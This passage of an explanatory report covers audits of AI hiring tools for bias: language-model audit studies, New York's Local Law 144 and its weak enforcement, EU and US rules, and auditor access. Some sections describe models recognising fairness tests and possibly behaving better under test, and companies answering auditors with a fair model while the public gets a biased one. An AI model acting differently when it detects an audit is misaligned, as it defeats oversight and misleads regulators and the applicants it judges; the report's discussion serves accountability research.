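|---|---|---|
| University of Washington, 2024 | Three models ranked CVs | White, 85% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues, one model from 2023 | Yes or no to an interview | White, by 2.1 points |
| Gao and colleagues, 13 later models | Yes or no to an interview | Black, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, or neither |
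| Karvonen and Marks, 2025 | Interview decisions with realistic details | Black, by up to 12 points, or neither |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026 | Rating, decision and ranking | Neither |

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real change in the models. Gao and colleagues used one method on every model and still found a reversal, which they attribute to newer training that aims to make models fairer. Their explanation is plausible, but they included only one model from 2023 and did not test the training itself.

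The audits also measured different things. The University of Washington figure of 85% shows how often one group came out ahead, not by how much, so it can't be compared directly with a gap of two percentage points. A coarse measure can also miss a bias altogether. In Facchini's test, GPT-4.1 agreed to fund every founder, but the amounts differed by thousands of euros, so an auditor who recorded only yes or no would have found no bias.

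Side-by-side tests have problems of their own. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. They also did so when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show whether race affects the rankings. If an auditor forbids ties, the model has to order identical applications by something else, such as their position in the list. In the rankings where applications differed, candidates gained 0.11 places from being listed first, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the margins of error overlap. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias.

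An uneven sample can also create the appearance of bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. The Black names in that sample were attached to different, weaker applications than the White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

Hofmann and colleagues' findings suggest that an audit that states an applicant's race and one that signals it through dialect may get opposite results from the same model. The wording of a job advert may also affect the result. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), most recent audits found that models favour women, but another study found that ChatGPT reproduced the stereotypes in adverts for male-dominated jobs when it screened candidates. Evidence from one country may not apply to another. *Can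 AI Judge You?* (2026) describes one Indian study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect.

An audit's result therefore applies only to the model, task, signal and way of asking that were tested. Two audits with different results contradict each other only if all four were the same, which is rare.

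### Whether artificial cases predict real decisions

Real applicants do not come in matched pairs, and models can often identify a test that uses them. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models an open-ended question about the purpose of a set of identical applications, and 89% of the answers identified it as a test of fairness or bias. The figure fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. If models show less bias when they detect a test, an obvious audit will understate their bias. Lukk found much larger gaps in disguised tests of charitable aid. But Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised hiring test found no clear bias either, so the effect of disguise seems to depend on the task.

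In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, a clear bias appeared only after they added realistic details to make the prompt more like a real employer's. If an employer audits a model with a generic prompt but then uses a different one, the audit has not tested the system that applicants will face.

The direction of a bias seems to carry over to new cases better than its size does. Facchini repeated the investment test with six pitches, from financial software to health technology, and six models. Founders from elite universities had the advantage in 35 of the 36 combinations. But for five of the models, the advantage was 1.6 to 2.7 times as large for one pitch as for another. *VIBE* (2026), a test of models that understand speech, found a similar pattern with accents. The measured bias was about four times as large when the models gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates, but the ranking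 of the models from most to least biased was similar on a second set of recordings. An artificial test may therefore show a company which of two models is more biased without predicting how many applicants the bias will affect.

The pymetrics study allows a rough comparison between tests before use and decisions in practice. The company tried to remove bias from every model it built, and company-funded outside researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected had been trained under a constraint against adverse impact. Real applicants still faced adverse impact at about one position in ten. The seven models may not have been responsible, but a check during training clearly did not guarantee fair results for applicants.

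Matched cases would not have exposed this problem. The algorithms used only data on how people played the games, so there was no name or race to change, and every matched pair would have received the same score. Auditors need matched cases to test whether a detail such as a name influences a decision, but they have to look at real outcomes to learn how different groups fare.

A stronger audit would combine two methods on the same system. The auditor would change one detail at a time in real applications and run them through the employer's own prompt and model, then compare the actual decisions by group and by position. Gao and colleagues used real job adverts, and Wang, Wang and Yang used real patient records, but neither team tested a system that an employer or hospital was using. Bommasani and colleagues had real decisions because pymetrics agreed to share its data, under terms that gave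 it no veto over the research, but they could not see whom the employers went on to hire.

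## Audits required by law, and what auditors are allowed to see

Pymetrics could have refused to share its data with researchers. A law can remove that choice by requiring audits, but lawmakers then have to decide what auditors must measure, who may do the audits and what happens after a bad result. New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, but researchers who looked for the results found few.

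### What Local Law 144 requires

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that screens candidates for jobs or promotions. Enforcement began in July 2023. Under the law and its rules, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

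The audit must report an impact ratio, the measure used earlier for pymetrics, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Suppose that 200 Black and 500 White candidates apply for a job, and the tool selects 60 of the Black candidates and 200 of the White ones. The selection rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio for Black candidates is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

A ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the result, as JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. An employer with that ratio can publish it and keep using the tool. The ratio might still hurt the employer in court, because the law leaves candidates free to sue.

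For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can miss a bias at the top of the scale. If half of every group scores above the median, all the ratios are 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates and they all come from one group.

Small groups make the ratios unreliable. The city's rules include a hypothetical audit of a tool that scores "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the highest-scoring groups, which gives a ratio of 0.33. But the example has 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median, and three more high scores would raise the ratio to about 0.67. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the rules do not require a margin of error for the other groups' ratios.

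An auditor can do all these calculations from a table of candidates' groups and results, without running the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The table can also combine data from several employers, which could hide the kind of gap in individual jobs that Bommasani and colleagues found.

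### Employers that publish no audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case.

This does not show that the other employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a tool's score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight needs no audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

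Published audits may also look better than average, because an employer that receives a poor ratio can give the tool slightly less weight and publish nothing. Even the results that are published seem to help job seekers little. *New Research*, from Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

### Enforcement in New York

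The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was sent to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

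The department checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data. Neither check covered employers that had not published an audit.

The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. DCWP had testified in June 2025 that it had received few complaints. It would probably receive few complaints even if many tools were biased, because a rejected candidate sees only one decision. The misdirected calls must have reduced the number of complaints further.

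The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to use the city's technical experts more. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, the two steps that would have done the most to reveal hidden violations.

Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes early action on hidden fees, subscriptions and gig workers' pay, but not on hiring algorithms. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and reported a bigger budget and a new data analysis division. It advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.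 Both law firms advise businesses on such risks and may have reason to stress them, but a larger staff with data analysts could at least check more audits.

Newer state laws rely less on mandatory audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell candidates about automated tools but not to audit them. Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when judging a discrimination claim, so employers have more reason to test thoroughly than they do under New York's law, which rewards doing the minimum.

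### The EU's duty to examine data

The EU's AI Act addresses bias at an earlier stage, in the data. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to prevent or reduce these biases. Such a check might have led Amazon to question ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. It would be much less useful against subliminal learning or values inherited from a base model.

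These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

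The amendments also address a conflict between bias testing and privacy. EU law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, religion or health. A new Article 4a allows developers to use such data to address bias, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be sufficient. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the article as extending an existing legal basis.

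Whether an auditor needs sensitive data depends on the test. An auditor using counterfactual pairs can invent the applicants, so the test doesn't require any real person's ethnicity. To learn how real applicants fared, someone has to link each decision to the applicant's demographic group, even if the final table contains only totals.

### Knowing who belongs to which group

An employer that never records race cannot feed it directly into a hiring tool, but it also cannot check whether the tool rejects one race more often. Recording race allows that check, but the employer could then misuse or lose sensitive data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for New York's audits, and their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties.

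Employers can ask candidates their race and sex, but many do not answer, as pymetrics found. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 leave these people out of the impact ratios and report only how many there were. That can hide a bias if the people who answer fare differently from those who don't.

In the earlier example, the tool selected 60 of 200 Black candidates. Suppose that only 100 of them stated their race, and that the tool selected 38 of these and 22 of the others. If the selection rate for White candidates is 40% whether or not they stated their race, the published ratio is 0.38/0.40, or 0.95, while the true ratio is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

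Auditors can also guess a person's group from a name or address, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the auditor puts a share e of each into the wrong one at random. Then

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If a tool selects 30% of one group and 40% of another, and an auditor guessing people's group from their names is wrong one time in five, the measured rates are 32% and 38%. The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this, but only if the errors are random. They may not be, because people with unusual names for their group may also have different chances of selection.

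A separate body could hold the data on race to reduce the privacy risk. The employer would send that body its decisions and receive only the totals for each group. Very small groups would still be a problem, because a total for two people reveals a lot about both.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

US federal policy on AI bias mainly addresses political bias. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, explains how agencies should apply the order. Models must be nonpartisan and must not favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

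The word "intentionally" matters because most of the biases researchers have found in language models were unintended. The memo does not explain how an agency should treat a model that favors one side because its raters did. Such a model might fail the general neutrality requirement even if its developer obeyed the specific prohibition.

Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
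- a summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the rules

They may also ask for the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts, but should avoid demanding a model's weights where practicable. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo does not ban any particular model.

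Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is hard to rebut, because the apparent size of a political slant depends heavily on the test, and a supplier could submit whichever test makes its model look least slanted. An agency could prevent this by choosing the questions itself and using them to test every model it considers. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

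### Whether black-box access is enough

Besides the difficulty of choosing the right inputs, Casper and colleagues object that an auditor with only black-box access cannot test the parts of a system separately, so a filter on the outputs may hide a fault in the underlying model. They add that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. An auditor who also had documents and training data could trace a bias to its source and design better tests.

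*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not sufficient. They disagree more directly with Google, which claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

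Later experiments, such as Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits and the tests with planted biases, give each side some support. For a specific question, such as whether a tool selects fewer women, a table of real decisions may be more useful than the model's weights. An outsider who can only send inputs cannot get that table either. The case for deeper access is strongest when nobody knows what the bias is or where it came from.

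### Companies that could answer auditors differently

A black-box audit relies on the auditor getting the same answers as everyone else. Researchers have shown in theoretical work that a company able to recognise an auditor's inputs could answer them with a fair model and use a biased one for the public. The auditor would then measure only the fair model, and asking more questions would not help as long as the company recognised them. Casper and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which a developer who knows the test changes the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

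The theory shows that such cheating is possible, not that companies do it. A model that can detect a test may also behave differently during it, even if its developer has done nothing dishonest.

Auditors can make cheating harder by sending inputs from ordinary accounts. They can also resubmit applications on which the company has already decided. Suppose that the fair model and the public one disagree on 3% of applications. If the auditor resubmits n of them, the chance of finding at least one mismatch is

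1 − 0.97^n

which is about 95% for 100 applications. A language model may also change its answer by chance, so the auditor would need to know how often that happens. The company must not be able to edit the earlier decisions either. Applicants' own letters would serve, or records that the company had to deposit with a regulator before the audit.

### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit auditors' access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Training data and conversation records may contain personal information about people who never agreed to an audit. Training methods are valuable partly because competitors do not know them, and an auditing firm may work for several competitors.

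Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can study a model's internals without taking a copy. The developer could keep the weights on its own computers and let the auditor run any analysis there, which they call "de facto white-box" access. Auditors could also work in a secure room or under legal duties of confidentiality, as they do in other industries.

Having auditors work in a secure room removes most of the risk that model weights will be stolen, though every additional person with access adds some risk. It protects privacy less, because auditors can still read users' conversations there. Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold the results of a bias test, since a table of selection rates reveals little about how a developer trained its model.

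### Who carries out the audit

The people with the most access to an AI system usually work for its developer, while those with the least reason to protect the developer can often see only the system's outputs.

| Auditor | Usual access | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Potentially everything | Want a better product, but face pressure to release it and may not be free to publish |
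| Firm hired by the developer or employer | Whatever the contract allows | Has a reputation to protect, but wants to be hired again |
| Independent researchers | Usually black-box, sometimes shared data | Do not depend on the company's approval, but striking results are easier to publish |
| Government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Has no product to sell, but may lack staff, expertise or political support |

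In early 2024, Casper and colleagues reported that developers did most evaluations of private models themselves and chose what to disclose. A developer's own staff are well placed to find a bias early, as OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins showed. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company has published all its results or only the favorable ones.

Local Law 144 tries to make hired auditors independent. They must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. But the company still chooses its auditor, so a firm with a reputation for harsh reports may lose business. A regulator could weaken the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

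Independent researchers can sometimes get better access while keeping control of their results, as Wilson and colleagues did when they audited pymetrics. But companies grant this access voluntarily, and those that suspect a serious bias have the least reason to agree.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems with a few hundred questions is weaker evidence than finding none in a full inspection. The summaries that New York requires must include the source of the data and the number of people left out, but they do not have to state whether the auditor examined the tool.
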